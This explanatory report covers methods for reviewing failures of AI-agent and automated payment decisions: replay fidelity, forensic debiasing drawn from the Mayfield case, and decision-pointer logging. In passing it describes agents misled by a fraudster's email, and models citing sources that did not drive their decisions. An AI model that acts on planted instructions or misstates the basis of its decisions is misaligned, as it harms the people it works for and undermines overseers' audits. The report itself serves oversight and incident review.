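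CausalFlow also counts a step as responsible if any of three proposed replacements leads to success. This can place responsibility on a step where nothing went wrong. For example, forcing the payment tool to hold the money would prevent the loss every time, even though the tool had only followed an instruction. Trying more replacements also makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck, as with any search through many signals.

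Researchers can also work in reverse, adding an error to a successful run. *Who&When Pro* built its 12,326 labeled failures this way, replaying each successful run exactly up to the point where it inserted the error. The benchmark kept only errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). The resulting labels are much more reliable than those from an expert's reading, but they cover only planted errors, which can be easier to spot than natural ones.

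Most planted faults do not cause a failure. *VERSE* (2026) inserted 3,868 single faults into successful runs, and 35.7% of them made the run fail. The failure rate was 44% to 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, but only 6.7% for faults in the agent's context. Two faults together caused failure 81% of the time, more often than either fault alone.

### What is hard to restore

Hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, may give different answers to the same request with the same settings. Shah attributes this to rounding in the calculations and to how the provider groups requests from different customers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled. Four comparisons are very few, and the temperature was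 1.0, but the result shows why a reviewer shouldn't assume that a fixed seed is enough to reproduce a response. Shah's method measures how often a replay reproduces the original actions, and a model running alone on a local computer with a fixed seed can reproduce them exactly.

Tools cause a different problem because they act on the world. A re-run that reaches the payment tool could send the money again. The reviewer can return recorded results or use a simulated tool, but the simulated tool has to respond as the real one would have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends replaying from recorded events and re-executing only what must change. It also describes an event record that lets a checker detect any action that took effect twice.

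The outside world may also have changed since the original run. *Trace2Eval* (2026) reconstructs the old environment from the tool results in a trace, because the trace contains no full copy of the files and settings. It replays each tool call, has a model score how well the new result matches the old one, and repairs the environment where the match is poor. But the trace contains little information about anything the original run never opened.

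The payment agents' checker, for example, never opened the call log. If a re-run makes it open the log, the reviewer must get the log from outside the original run's records. Today's log may include a call that the company made to the customer after discovering the fraud, and the checker could mistake that call for the missing confirmation.

Even with a perfect copy, a re-run can measure less than the reviewer intended. Suppose the researcher had also written "confirmed by phone" in the customer's file. Deleting the report from the checker's context would leave the file unchanged, so the checker could still find the false confirmation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that such a test measures the effect of what the agent was shown, given the state the world was already in. To measure the full effect of the researcher's error, the company would have to restart from a point before the error or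 remove both the report and the file entry.

### Copies that agree but are wrong

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp reported a test of whether copies restored from a snapshot continue as the original run did. They used a simulated environment and replaced the language model with a fixed script. Tool calls failed at random, 5% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored five copies from it and compared what the copies did next with what the live run did.

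The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the live run at 9 of them with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one.

The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number stream. A computer typically produces "random" numbers as a fixed sequence that depends on a starting seed. The live run had already used part of that sequence, but every copy restarted it, so different tool calls failed in the copies than in the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, the copies matched the live run at all 24 points. Rebuilding the state by repeating the run from the start with the same seed also worked.

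The final grade was the same in every case because the script kept retrying failed calls. A reviewer who compared only the outcomes would have concluded that the snapshots were accurate. Nobody has yet measured whether such differences would change how an agent that uses a language model behaves.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behavior with a re-run should publish a replay certificate. This is a measured rate of agreement between an unedited restored run and a separate reference run, with the required level set in advance. It takes one of two forms:

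- If the explanation depends on the exact course of events, the restored run must match the reference run step by step, with the same random draws.
- If it depends only on how often something happens, repeated runs from the restored state must give similar rates to repeated reference runs, within a stated margin.

They also ask for a check that the comparison can detect a real difference. They found no such certificate in DoVer, REFLECT, Who&When Pro or Causal Agent Replay, and their own test does not apply the full standard either. Canale and Soulis come close by checking every restored tool result, in a simulation with deterministic tools.

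Because the live run is over, an incident reviewer also has to compare the re-run with the recorded trace. This works for a fixed program, which should read the same values and make the same decision when re-run. For a language model, one recorded run isn't enough to show that the restored system has the same tendencies as the original.

### Re-running the payment

The original payment program follows a fixed rule, so its decision depends only on what it receives and when. Suppose the company re-runs the payment on a test computer. If the company reproduces the original arrival times, the behavior score again arrives after 240 milliseconds and counts as zero. Otherwise, the score might arrive after 80 milliseconds because the test computer is less busy.

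| What the reviewer changes | Arrival times restored | Arrival times not restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Release | Release |
| Delete the note | Release | Release |
| Deliver the behavior score on time | Release | Release (it was already on time) |
| Make the customer untrusted | Release | Hold |
| Make the customer untrusted and deliver the score on time | Hold | Hold |
| Raise the list-match score to 0.80 | Hold | Hold |

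Re-runs with the arrival times restored confirm that the late score and the trusted status each stopped the behavior score from triggering a hold. Without those times, the trusted status alone appears to have caused the release. The company might then change its trusted list but not its time limit, and the next late score could let another fraud through.

The unedited re-run releases the payment just as the original did, so the outcome doesn't reveal this mistake. The reviewer would notice it only by comparing the values the program read, which were zero in the original and 0.91 in the re-run. If the company had saved only the scoring service's entry, the two runs would look the same.

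### One payment or payments in general?

For the fixed program, one accurate re-run per change is enough to show what would have happened to this payment. These re-runs can establish that the list-match score was a but-for cause and that the note made no difference. Whether the late score counts as a cause still depends on the definition of "cause".

Re-running the payment many times with new arrival times shows what usually lets such payments through, rather than what let this one through. If the score arrives late in 2 of 100 runs, making the customer untrusted would produce 98 holds. The company would learn that its trusted list is usually the cause, but in this case the score was late, so removing the customer from the list would not have produced a hold.

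Re-running a language model's decision usually gives the reviewer only rates, even when the original conditions are restored accurately. Suppose the payment agents release the payment in 80 of 100 runs with the fraudster's email and in 30 of 100 without it. Ignoring sampling error, the email raises the chance of release by 50 percentage points. But the original run happened once, and nobody can observe what the same random choices would have produced without the email.

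The rates still limit the possible answers. Suppose 80 of 100 sets of random choices lead to a release with the email, and 30 lead to a release without it. At least 10 must lead to a release both ways, since 80 and 30 add up to 110, and at most 30 can. Of the 80 releases with the email, between 50 and 70 would have been holds without it, so the probability that the email made the difference in the original run is between 63% and 88%.

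Re-running a local model with the same seed does not remove this uncertainty. Once the text changes, the same random number may select a different word, and the two runs soon have little in common. Shah leaves matching random choices across such runs for later work.

Equal release rates do not rule out an effect on the original run either. If the agents released 80 of 100 payments both with and without the email, up to 20 of the 80 releases with the email could still have depended on it, offset by an equal number of runs in which the email led to a hold. The reviewer could say that the email did not make a release more likely overall, but the chance that the original release depended on it could still be as high as 25%.

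## How can a review be run so that the answer is not chosen to fit the outcome?

A reviewer who uses logs, explanations and re-runs still has to choose what to test and how to read the results, and knowing the outcome can influence those choices. Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they know which suspect the police have in mind. The FBI made some of the remedies for this standard only after a well-documented mistake in 2004.

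### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. An examiner named Green marked seven points where a ridge ended or split, then searched a database of more than 47 million people. The software returned a list of candidates that included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Green concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for 14 days. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who was not in the database.

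The US Department of Justice Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006) compares Green's reading of the print before and after he saw Mayfield's. Afterward, he changed the type of four of his seven points and moved a fifth by one ridge, and each change brought his reading closer to Mayfield's print. Four of the five original readings had been right. Green later charted 15 points of agreement. Ten corresponded to real features of both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers, an extremely unusual coincidence, but the other five matched nothing on Daoud's. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's print had suggested those five to Green, and called this circular reasoning.

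Green told investigators that he ignored his original coding when he compared prints, so he never had to explain why it was wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who rereads a payment log after learning of the fraud has no record of how each entry looked before.

The examiners also counted tiny details that seemed to match and dismissed others that did not. The Inspector General cites an Interpol guideline under which examiners should ask whether they would have accepted a difference in the same blurred area. The payment reviewer could similarly ask whether anyone would have cited the unread note in defense of the release if it had contained reassurance instead of a warning.

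Even the reviews of this error disagreed about its causes. A panel of seven experts, which met for two days in June 2004, blamed the pressure of a famous case and the power of a computer match. The Inspector General had more time and evidence, and used comparison cases to reject both explanations. The examiners had been under the same pressure with the other Madrid prints, yet had failed to identify most of them. Green had also run at least seven other database searches without declaring a match.

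The panel also said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" his colleagues' checks. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence for this, partly because an independent expert appointed by the court had made the same mistake. That argument is weaker, because although the expert had no colleague to please, he knew the FBI's answer and later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

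Mayfield is Muslim, and some accounts of the case, which researchers use to illustrate bias, treat his religion as a cause of the error. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from a US research center for forensic statistics, suggests that his religion might have biased the examiners. It adds that he was on a watch list for representing someone accused of terrorism. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the examiners knew neither his religion nor his clients when they declared the match. They had learned both by April 13, when the Spanish police disputed it. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more skeptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American advertisements. The information may therefore have delayed the correction, but it could not have caused the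 original match.

### Recording a reading before seeing the answer

In sequential unmasking, examiners record their reading of the evidence before they see information that could sway it. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, 2015) proposed a version in which fingerprint examiners would study the crime-scene print by itself and state how confident they were in their reading before seeing the suspect's print.

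Examiners could still change their minds, but the limits would depend on how confident they were at first. Revising a tentative reading is reasonable, but revising a confident one should lead to further checks, such as a review by another examiner who does not know the result. A laboratory could also forbid changes to confident readings. Dror cites an FBI study in which examiners who made wrong identifications had often substantially revised their readings after seeing the suspect's print.

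Many forensic tasks involve no such comparison, so Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021. It orders all the information in a case by three criteria:

- *Biasing power* is how strongly the information pushes an examiner toward one conclusion.
- *Objectivity* is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it.
- *Relevance* is how essential it is to the task.

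*Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Operation makalu air crash* applies these criteria to identifying crash victims by their teeth. Asking relatives whether the victim had a particular tooth extracted is strongly biasing. A photograph of the teeth is usually more objective than a dental chart, and a record of fillings is more relevant than a history of gum disease.

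Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the criteria into a worksheet. For each item, the user notes where it came from, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and describes how to limit its influence. Low ratings are better, so the scales run toward subjectivity and irrelevance. These are some of the suggested ratings:

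| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, compared directly | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

An examiner needs to see the suspect's print, but because it can also bias their judgment, they should see it late. When a database search ranks candidate prints, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that another analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would see the scores only after making a first judgment, and would have to document and justify any change to that judgment. Ideally, someone other than the examiner should fill in the worksheet used to rate the information, because rating a confession, for example, requires knowing about it.

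### Checks by someone who does not know the answer

In blind verification, another examiner repeats the work without knowing the original conclusion. Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, an opinion article by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, describes a Rhode Island case in which verification was not blind. Three examiners matched cartridge cases to a gun even though basic design features ruled it out, and the later examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Scurich also mentions a prominent examiner who testified that in more than 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first.

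Dror reports in a 2025 review that an Oregon court barred prosecutors in April 2024 from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusion, because the second examiner already knew what the first had concluded.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the changes the FBI made after the Mayfield error. Examiners had to finish and document their analysis of a print before looking at any suspect's prints. If they used a feature they had not marked at first, they had to record it on a second photograph, which kept the original reading intact.

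An internal FBI team had also proposed adding decoy prints to the material that verifiers received. Staff found convincing decoys difficult and slow to make, so the laboratory instead required blind verification when an examiner had reached a conclusion about only one print. It considered the risk of error highest in those cases. The requirement also covered conclusions that ruled the suspect out, so verifiers could not assume that somebody had already found a match. Supervisors chose verifiers from a different team and gave them unmarked photographs. The examiners the inspectors interviewed said they could not guess the original conclusion.

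An evidence line-up uses decoys more directly. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner has to match the evidence to the correct sample among several, some of which are decoys. If the examiner picks a decoy, the mistake is obvious. When the only sample is the suspect's, the comparison itself can't reveal a wrong match.

### How well do these methods work?

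The evidence that irrelevant information biases examiners is stronger than the evidence that these methods solve the problem. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite experiments on line-ups with fingerprints, handwriting and hair. They lower their rating for the biasing power of a suspect's sample from 4 to 2 when the examiner uses a line-up, and attribute the improvement to examiners becoming more cautious. This prevents false matches, but it may also cause examiners to miss true ones.

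Disagreements between FBI fingerprint examiners were extremely rare before 2004, but by 2011 every examiner the inspectors interviewed had been involved in at least a few, which suggests that verifiers had become more independent. However, the laboratory had changed several procedures at once, so the improvement may not be due to blinding. The FBI also said it had issued no fingerprint report with a known error since the Mayfield case, but this does not rule out undiscovered errors.

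The order of information does not always matter. In an experiment reported in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death, such as homicide or suicide, in cases of a single gunshot wound. They relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first. When the autopsy came first, they changed their initial conclusions to fit the circumstances. This may have been sensible, because the autopsy was relatively little help in determining the manner of death. Recording an initial judgment still shows how much later information changed it, even when recording it does not prevent the change.

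Researchers still disagree about the method. In 2025, Oberlader and Verschuere reported that ordering case information did not protect against bias in assessments of criminal risk. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride defended the method's benefits in a commentary. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) is a reply to that commentary.

Another objection is that examiners may shield themselves from information they need. *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021) discusses the death of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer killed by kneeling on his neck. The pathologist declined to watch the video of the restraint before the autopsy, saying this would avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that an investigation of a sudden death in custody starts with the circumstances before it, and that nobody should hide them.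 Dror and Kukucka had themselves used the case as an example of sequencing that could impede an investigation, so the disagreement is mainly about how to decide what to withhold.

Freeman and Strömmer suggest changing a detail that should not matter, such as the race of the people involved, and asking whether the conclusion would change. A payment reviewer could imagine the same log with an honest customer. If the note no longer seems important, it looked like a cause only because of the fraud. They also suggest asking how likely the outcome would have been without the suspected cause. Like the but-for test, this fails when the outcome had more than one sufficient cause.

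Laboratories have adopted sequential unmasking unevenly. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used it, but that few had published accounts of how. Scurich writes that some European laboratories use it but that it is not yet widely used in the United States. According to Dror's 2025 review, more than 40% of requests for fingerprint examinations still include the suspect's criminal history.

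### Preregistration and blind analysis

Scientists similarly limit their own choices through preregistration, which means filing a dated plan of the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the results. This removes much of the freedom that produced false positives in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined heart-disease trials funded by a US health institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted based on their plans, before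 any results existed. Neither comparison was a randomized experiment. The later trials may have tested less promising treatments, and psychologists may choose advance acceptance for riskier ideas.

In a blind analysis, researchers develop their method on altered data, for instance with the values of a key variable shuffled. They run it on the real data only after settling every choice. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) assigned 120 teams with the same data and questions to either blind analysis or preregistration. The teams that used blind analysis departed from their plans less often, and both methods took about the same time.

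An incident reviewer usually learns the outcome before writing a plan, so the plan is a weaker safeguard than a true preregistration. It can still prevent the reviewer from choosing a definition of cause after seeing which team would be blamed under it. As in blind analysis, the reviewer can also develop the tests on logs of other payments before opening the log of the incident.

### A procedure for the payment

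A company could combine these methods in seven steps. They require at least a coordinator, who knows about the fraud and prepares the material, and an analyst, who does not know about the fraud.

1. **Seal the logs.** The coordinator copies the logs, the rule, the settings and the model versions before anyone repairs the system, and records who has access to the copies.
2. **List every signal.** An engineer lists everything the pipeline could have produced for a payment, working from the system's design and not from this payment's log. The list therefore includes the device record and other signals that may turn out to look normal.
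3. **Write down the definition of cause and the tests.** The company might decide to look for the smallest set of changes that would have led to a hold. The plan names each change, such as a list-match score of 0.80, a behavior score that arrives on time, or an untrusted customer. It requires re-runs with the original arrival times, both singly and in combination.
4. **Hide the incident among ordinary cases.** The coordinator mixes the payment with 19 other released payments and removes everything recorded after each decision, such as the customer's complaint. Some batches should contain no incident, so that the analyst does not go looking for one.
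5. **Have the analyst read every case.** For each payment, the analyst answers the same questions: which values the program read, which changes would have led to a hold, whether anything in the log deserved action, and how confident the analyst is in each answer.
6. **Reveal the outcome.** The analyst may revise any answer but must keep the original and give a reason. If a confident answer changes, another analyst who does not know the outcome considers the same question.
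7. **Report every candidate.** The report includes the signals the analyst rejected, the tests that found no effect and every revision.

By the worksheet's criteria, the analyst should start with the deciding program's record of what it read, because that record is objective, relevant and hardly biasing. The analyst should learn of the fraud last, because it is strongly biasing and irrelevant to what the program read, although it matters later for calculating the loss. The analyst should also have the arrival times from the start, since they are part of the circumstances of the decision.

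The resulting record might look like this:

| Candidate or question | Answer before the outcome | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Low list-match score | But-for cause (certain) | No change |
| Late score and trusted status | Together, a cause (certain) | No change |
| The value 0.91 | Rejected because the program never read it (certain) | No change |
| Language model's note | Rejected because the program never read it (certain) | No change |
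| Should the program read such notes? | Probably unnecessary (unsure) | Yes |
| Was the 200-millisecond limit reasonable? | Yes (confident) | No |

The analyst can cite the loss to justify changing the answer about the notes, because the first answer was tentative. The changed answer about the time limit goes to another analyst who doesn't know about the fraud. If that person also considers the limit reasonable, the report should say so.

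Hiding the outcome adds little to the first four answers, because the rule is fixed and anyone can check the arithmetic. It matters more for the last two, which depend on judgment, and for reviews of decisions by language models. For example, a reviewer's opinion on whether the researcher agent should have believed the fraudster's email may change after the money has gone.

The ordinary payments also serve as control cases. The analyst could pick the most worrying of the 20 payments before learning which one was fraudulent. A correct pick would be only modest evidence that the fraudulent payment carried a distinctive warning, because a random pick would be correct 5% of the time.

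### Which steps have researchers tested?

The evidence for recording a first reading, hiding the outcome, limiting revisions and preregistering comes from forensic science and academic research, not from reviews of AI incidents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did something similar to preregistration with AI agents when they fixed their standard for usable data before looking at any outcomes. For AI failures, researchers have tested re-runs and comparisons with ordinary runs, but mostly in benchmarks and simulations. The seven steps together are therefore a reasonable proposal, not an established method.

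One result from AI research suggests that hiding information can make a review less accurate. The model that Chen and colleagues tested named the right step less often when it was not given the correct answer to the task. It was still told that the run had failed, so this was not a test of hiding the outcome. But the result supports revealing information later instead of withholding it for good.

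### Cost, urgency and famous incidents

The blind reading takes most of the extra time. Reading 20 cases would take nine hours at the speed of Zhang and colleagues' experts. Ordinary payments are much easier to find than the FBI's decoy prints were to make, because the company already has thousands of them. The company could still follow the FBI and reserve the full procedure for cases where an error would be most serious, using only steps 1, 2, 3 and 7 for the rest.

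A language model could be a cheaper blind reader than a person. The company controls the prompt, so it can leave out the outcome, but it must also leave out hints such as a request to explain "the failure". Current models still often misidentify the relevant step in a long log, so a person would have to check the answer.

Urgent repairs do not have to wait for the review. If more frauds could get through the same gap, the company should seal the logs, then immediately tighten the time limit or suspend the trusted list. The record should describe this as a precaution, so that nobody later treats the choice of repair as a finding about the cause. If an official form requires an early answer, the company can list the possible causes and state which ones it has tested.

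Acting quickly is more dangerous when it commits people to an answer. Two days after the Spanish police disputed the Mayfield match, the FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why they disagreed. The Inspector General wrote that the FBI should have learned the police's reasons and had someone who had not yet taken a position examine the prints.

Some outcomes, such as those of the Uber crash and the Minab strike, are too well known to hide from investigators. A coordinator could still give an outside specialist an extract without names or dates and ask a narrow question, such as what a program would predict from a given series of sensor readings. The investigators can also settle their definition and tests before opening the logs, although their list of suspected causes may already reflect the news.

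Records from before the outcome are especially important when everyone involved in a review already knows the outcome. The Inspector General's staff knew that the Mayfield match was wrong, and so did the examiners they interviewed. The FBI had kept no written account of how the examiners explained the differences between the prints, so the investigators had to rely on memory for that. They had better evidence of the circular reasoning, because the database search had preserved the seven points that Green marked before he saw Mayfield's print.

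## How can a log record which signals a decision used as it is made?

The payment company's log doesn't show which signals the program read, and even a careful review can't recover information that nobody recorded. That information existed only briefly, inside the program, as it applied its rule. A decision pointer written at that moment would have preserved it.

### Why timestamps and a reference number fall short

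The payment's reference number only groups the entries, and timestamps can be wrong. Even accurate timestamps would not show whether the program used a signal. Suppose the language model finished its note 50 milliseconds before the program decided, but the program never opened it. A reader of the log would naturally assume that the program had the warning in the note.

Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, makes the same point about research software in which a model's output determines the next step. A record that task B followed task A does not explain why the software ran B instead of C. For that, the record must include the model's version, the exact input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting action. If the model gave a confidence estimate, that may belong in the record too.

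Signals can also change after the decision. The fraud team might score the payment again the next day with a newer model, and the company might take the customer off the trusted list as soon as it discovers the fraud. A reviewer who later looks up the score or the customer's trusted status will then find a value that the program did not have when it made the decision.

### A decision pointer for the payment

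A decision pointer avoids these problems by naming each signal exactly. Every signal needs a unique identifier and a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the signal's content that changes if the content does. The identifier alone isn't enough, because a service might overwrite a score and keep the same identifier. The pointer for the fraudulent payment could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
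|---|---|
| Decision | D-4471, for payment P-2093 |
| Rule | Version 12 (list threshold 0.80, behavior threshold 0.90, time limit 200 milliseconds) |
| List-match score | L-88, version 1, fingerprint 3f9a…, value 0.62 |
| Behavior score | Request B-89, nothing received within 200 milliseconds, zero used instead |
| Trusted list | Version 118, fingerprint c07d…, customer found |
| Other inputs | None |
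| Action | Release |

The pointer identifies the request rather than the 0.91 score, because the score has not arrived when the program writes the entry. When the score arrives 40 milliseconds later, the program writes a separate entry recording that the answer to request B-89 was 0.91 and came after decision D-4471. A reviewer can then connect the two entries without mistaking the score for an input to the decision.

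The record contradicts several explanations that would otherwise sound reasonable:

| False account | What the pointer shows |
|---|---|
| The program saw a score of 0.91 and released the payment anyway | No behavior score arrived before the decision |
| The fraud model found nothing suspicious and returned a zero | The zero replaced a late score |
| The trusted list overrode a high score | The program had no high score to override |
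| The program dismissed a warning about the bank details | The note was not an input |
| The customer was not on the trusted list | The customer was on version 118, whatever the list contains today |

Even with the pointer, the reviewer has to apply version 12 of the rule to other values, including the 0.91 from the later entry, to determine whether the late score caused the loss.

Pointers are also useful when a signal turns out to be wrong. If a fraudster had added names to version 118 of the trusted list, the company could search for every decision that read that version. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested this kind of search on a simulated process for approving a new vendor. In each of three runs, after a privacy policy changed, a system that had recorded what each task depended on repeated one task, while a system without those records repeated all six to be safe. Both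 ended up with current results.

### Parents and links in tracing

Many companies already trace requests as they pass from one program to another. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, a widely used open specification, calls each timed operation a span. Each span has its own identifier and a trace identifier shared by all spans for the same request. The trace identifier serves the same purpose as the payment's reference number.

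A span can also record its parent, the operation that started it. When the payment program calls the scoring service, the scoring span becomes a child of the program's span, even if the answer comes too late to use. A diagram of the trace would therefore show the scoring operation directly beneath a decision made without its result.

Span links are closer to what a reviewer needs. According to Datadog's *Span Links*, they connect operations that are causally related but are not parent and child. The payment program could link its decision to each operation whose output it read. Operations can be causally related without the program reading their output, so the company would have to allow a link only when the program reads a value. Because a link identifies an operation rather than its output, the program would also have to record the output's version and fingerprint.

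### Provenance for prompts and model decisions

A log that follows the web standard PROV-DM would record that the scoring service generated the 0.91, and that the decision used the list-match score and version 118 of the trusted list. It would have no "used" relation between the decision and the note.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It links each model call to the prompt and model used, and records the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature. It also links the call to the response it generated, and attributes that response to the agent. If the agent then runs a tool that relies on the response, the tool is linked to the call. Developers add a marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and the software records this information as the agent runs.

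Souza and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on a system for controlling a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds each layer, sensor data goes to a physics model that scores the possible settings for upcoming layers, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one mistake can affect many that follow. Because the scheme records how these steps connect, a user can trace a bad layer back through earlier choices, prompts and sensor readings. The demonstration did not test accuracy, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

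PROV-AGENT is designed mainly for models that take prompts. Alnasir points out that other models also make decisions that need explaining, and a classifier such as the payment company's fraud model has no prompt to record. For those models, the record has to include the prepared input data and the policy that turned the output into an action.

### The draft "Agent Audit Trail"

No logging standard for AI agents yet requires a decision pointer. One proposal is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The latest version found is dated August 19, 2026, and expires on February 19, 2027. The IETF's status page listed an earlier version, from March, as an individual's draft with no publication stream, which means no IETF group had taken it on. The draft states that it should be cited only as work in progress.

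The draft requires a decision entry to state the type of decision, such as "approve" or "reject". The entry may also include a confidence score, the policy that applied, the number of alternatives considered and a fingerprint of the model's reasoning. The entry has no field for the signals used in the decision. An optional fingerprint covers the agent's input as a whole. A reviewer can use it to check a complete reconstruction of the input, but not to identify a document missing from an incomplete one.

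Each entry has a required parent field, but it identifies only the entry immediately before it. If the system logged the unread note just before the release, the note would be the release's parent. A reviewer who took "parent" to mean "cause" would attribute the release to the one signal that played no part in it.

The August version now requires systems that the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk to log an entry before any action that moves money, and another with the result. For agents above its two lowest levels of trust, it now recommends that a separate component write the log. The draft also advises software to preserve unfamiliar fields in an entry's details, so a company could add a decision pointer there without breaking the format.

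Another IETF draft argues that existing audit systems often record isolated events. It proposes linking records of a user's intent, any delegation to an agent, the authorization and the execution. Those links would help establish who allowed a payment, which is a different question from what the program read before releasing it.

### When a language model makes the decision

All of these records are less informative when a language model makes the decision. Suppose the payment company gives a model 40 items, including both scores, the customer's history and the warning about changed bank details. The model processes its whole context to produce an answer, so an accurate list of what it read would include all 40.

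The list can still rule out signals. If the warning was not in the context, the model could not have relied on it directly. To support that conclusion, the log must contain the exact prompt the model received, because software often shortens or summarizes material to make it fit. A log of the documents the search component found would not be enough, since some may never have reached the model.

The company can shorten the list by having the model request each signal through a tool instead of supplying everything at the start. A signal that the model never requested, and didn't receive any other way, can't have affected its answer. The reviewer then knows more about what the model accessed, but a model can request a document and not use it.

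The company could ask the model to cite the signals it relied on. Like the model's other written reasoning, a citation is only its own claim, and may omit signals that mattered or include ones that didn't. A pointer for a language model should therefore list the items supplied to the model in one field and the items it cited in another. Neither field measures how much an item influenced the decision, which still requires running the model again many times.

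### Right actions with wrong citations

A company can at least check whether a citation is appropriate. Salas compares the records a model cites with those that properly govern the action, which must be in force, have authority and apply to the case. The model must cite only governing records, and if the decision needs all of them, it must cite them all.

Salas tested this with five invented cases and 13 company records, which included drafts, expired waivers and research notes as well as valid policies. The model, Phi-4, handled each case three times. In the simplest setup, it received the four best search results and gave an action with citations in one step. The other two setups could first make a separate call to the model to judge which records applied. One made this call in every run, and the other made it only when the model had signaled a need to check which rules applied.

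| Setup | Right action | Runs that cited a record that did not govern |
|---|---|---|
| Act and cite in one step | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Separate check when the model signaled a need | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Separate check every time | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

A test of the actions alone would have rated the three setups equally. The six runs with bad citations all came from two of the five cases, a harmless change to an internal design theme and an unresolved proposal about biometric data. No record governed either case, so the model should have cited nothing. It cited a public branding standard and an exception for internal tools in the first case, and a research note in the second, despite instructions to reject research notes and narrow exceptions.

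The perfect result in the second row should be read with care because the model never signaled a need to check the harmless case, so it didn't search for records there and had none to cite wrongly. The setups with a separate check also made 20% and 37% more model calls in total. Salas acknowledges that the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra call and how much from recording its result.

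A model can also cite an appropriate source that didn't influence its decision. It could take its answer from a research note, then cite the policy that justifies it, and still pass Salas's test. A company can use the test to check whether a decision had a valid basis, but an incident reviewer needs further evidence to find out what produced it.

### A completeness rule that blocked everything

Salas also tried a fixed rule that listed the types of source each case required and passed the case to a person if any were missing. In tests on Salas's own cases, the model never proposed consulting a person in the 12 runs with a required source missing, but the rule forced it to do so every time. The rule never intervened in the 120 runs with complete evidence.

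The rule then failed on 30 sets of documents prepared by AI agents working separately from the rule's design. Other AI reviewers judged 23 of the sets incomplete and seven complete. The rule blocked all 30, so it was 77% accurate but did not distinguish complete sets from incomplete ones. Salas then adjusted how the rule interpreted the documents and tested it on a larger collection, where it let through only three of 20 complete sets.

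A payment company could make a similar mistake by refusing to release any payment whose pointer lacks an expected signal. It would then hold every payment with a late score, and most of those payments are honest. The pointer can instead record which signal was missing and what the program used in its place, as the example pointer does. This keeps the evidence without turning the logging format into a new payment rule. If the company wants a rule that blocks payments with incomplete records, it should test that rule on complete cases that somebody else prepared.

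### Rules that can read only the log

The example pointer contains the line "Other inputs: None". A programmer wrote that line and may have forgotten to list something else the program reads, such as a saved setting or a cached score.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a design that closes this gap. Janus is software that stands between an AI agent and actions such as payments. It decides by applying rules only to what the log already contains, so a value that was not yet in the log could not have been used in the decision. The log holds values the agent declared, results published by earlier steps, and answers from people or other programs. Janus saves a record of each decision before the action may go ahead, listing the requirements, the policy version and the grounds. An auditor with a copy of the log can reapply the rules to check every decision without calling the model.

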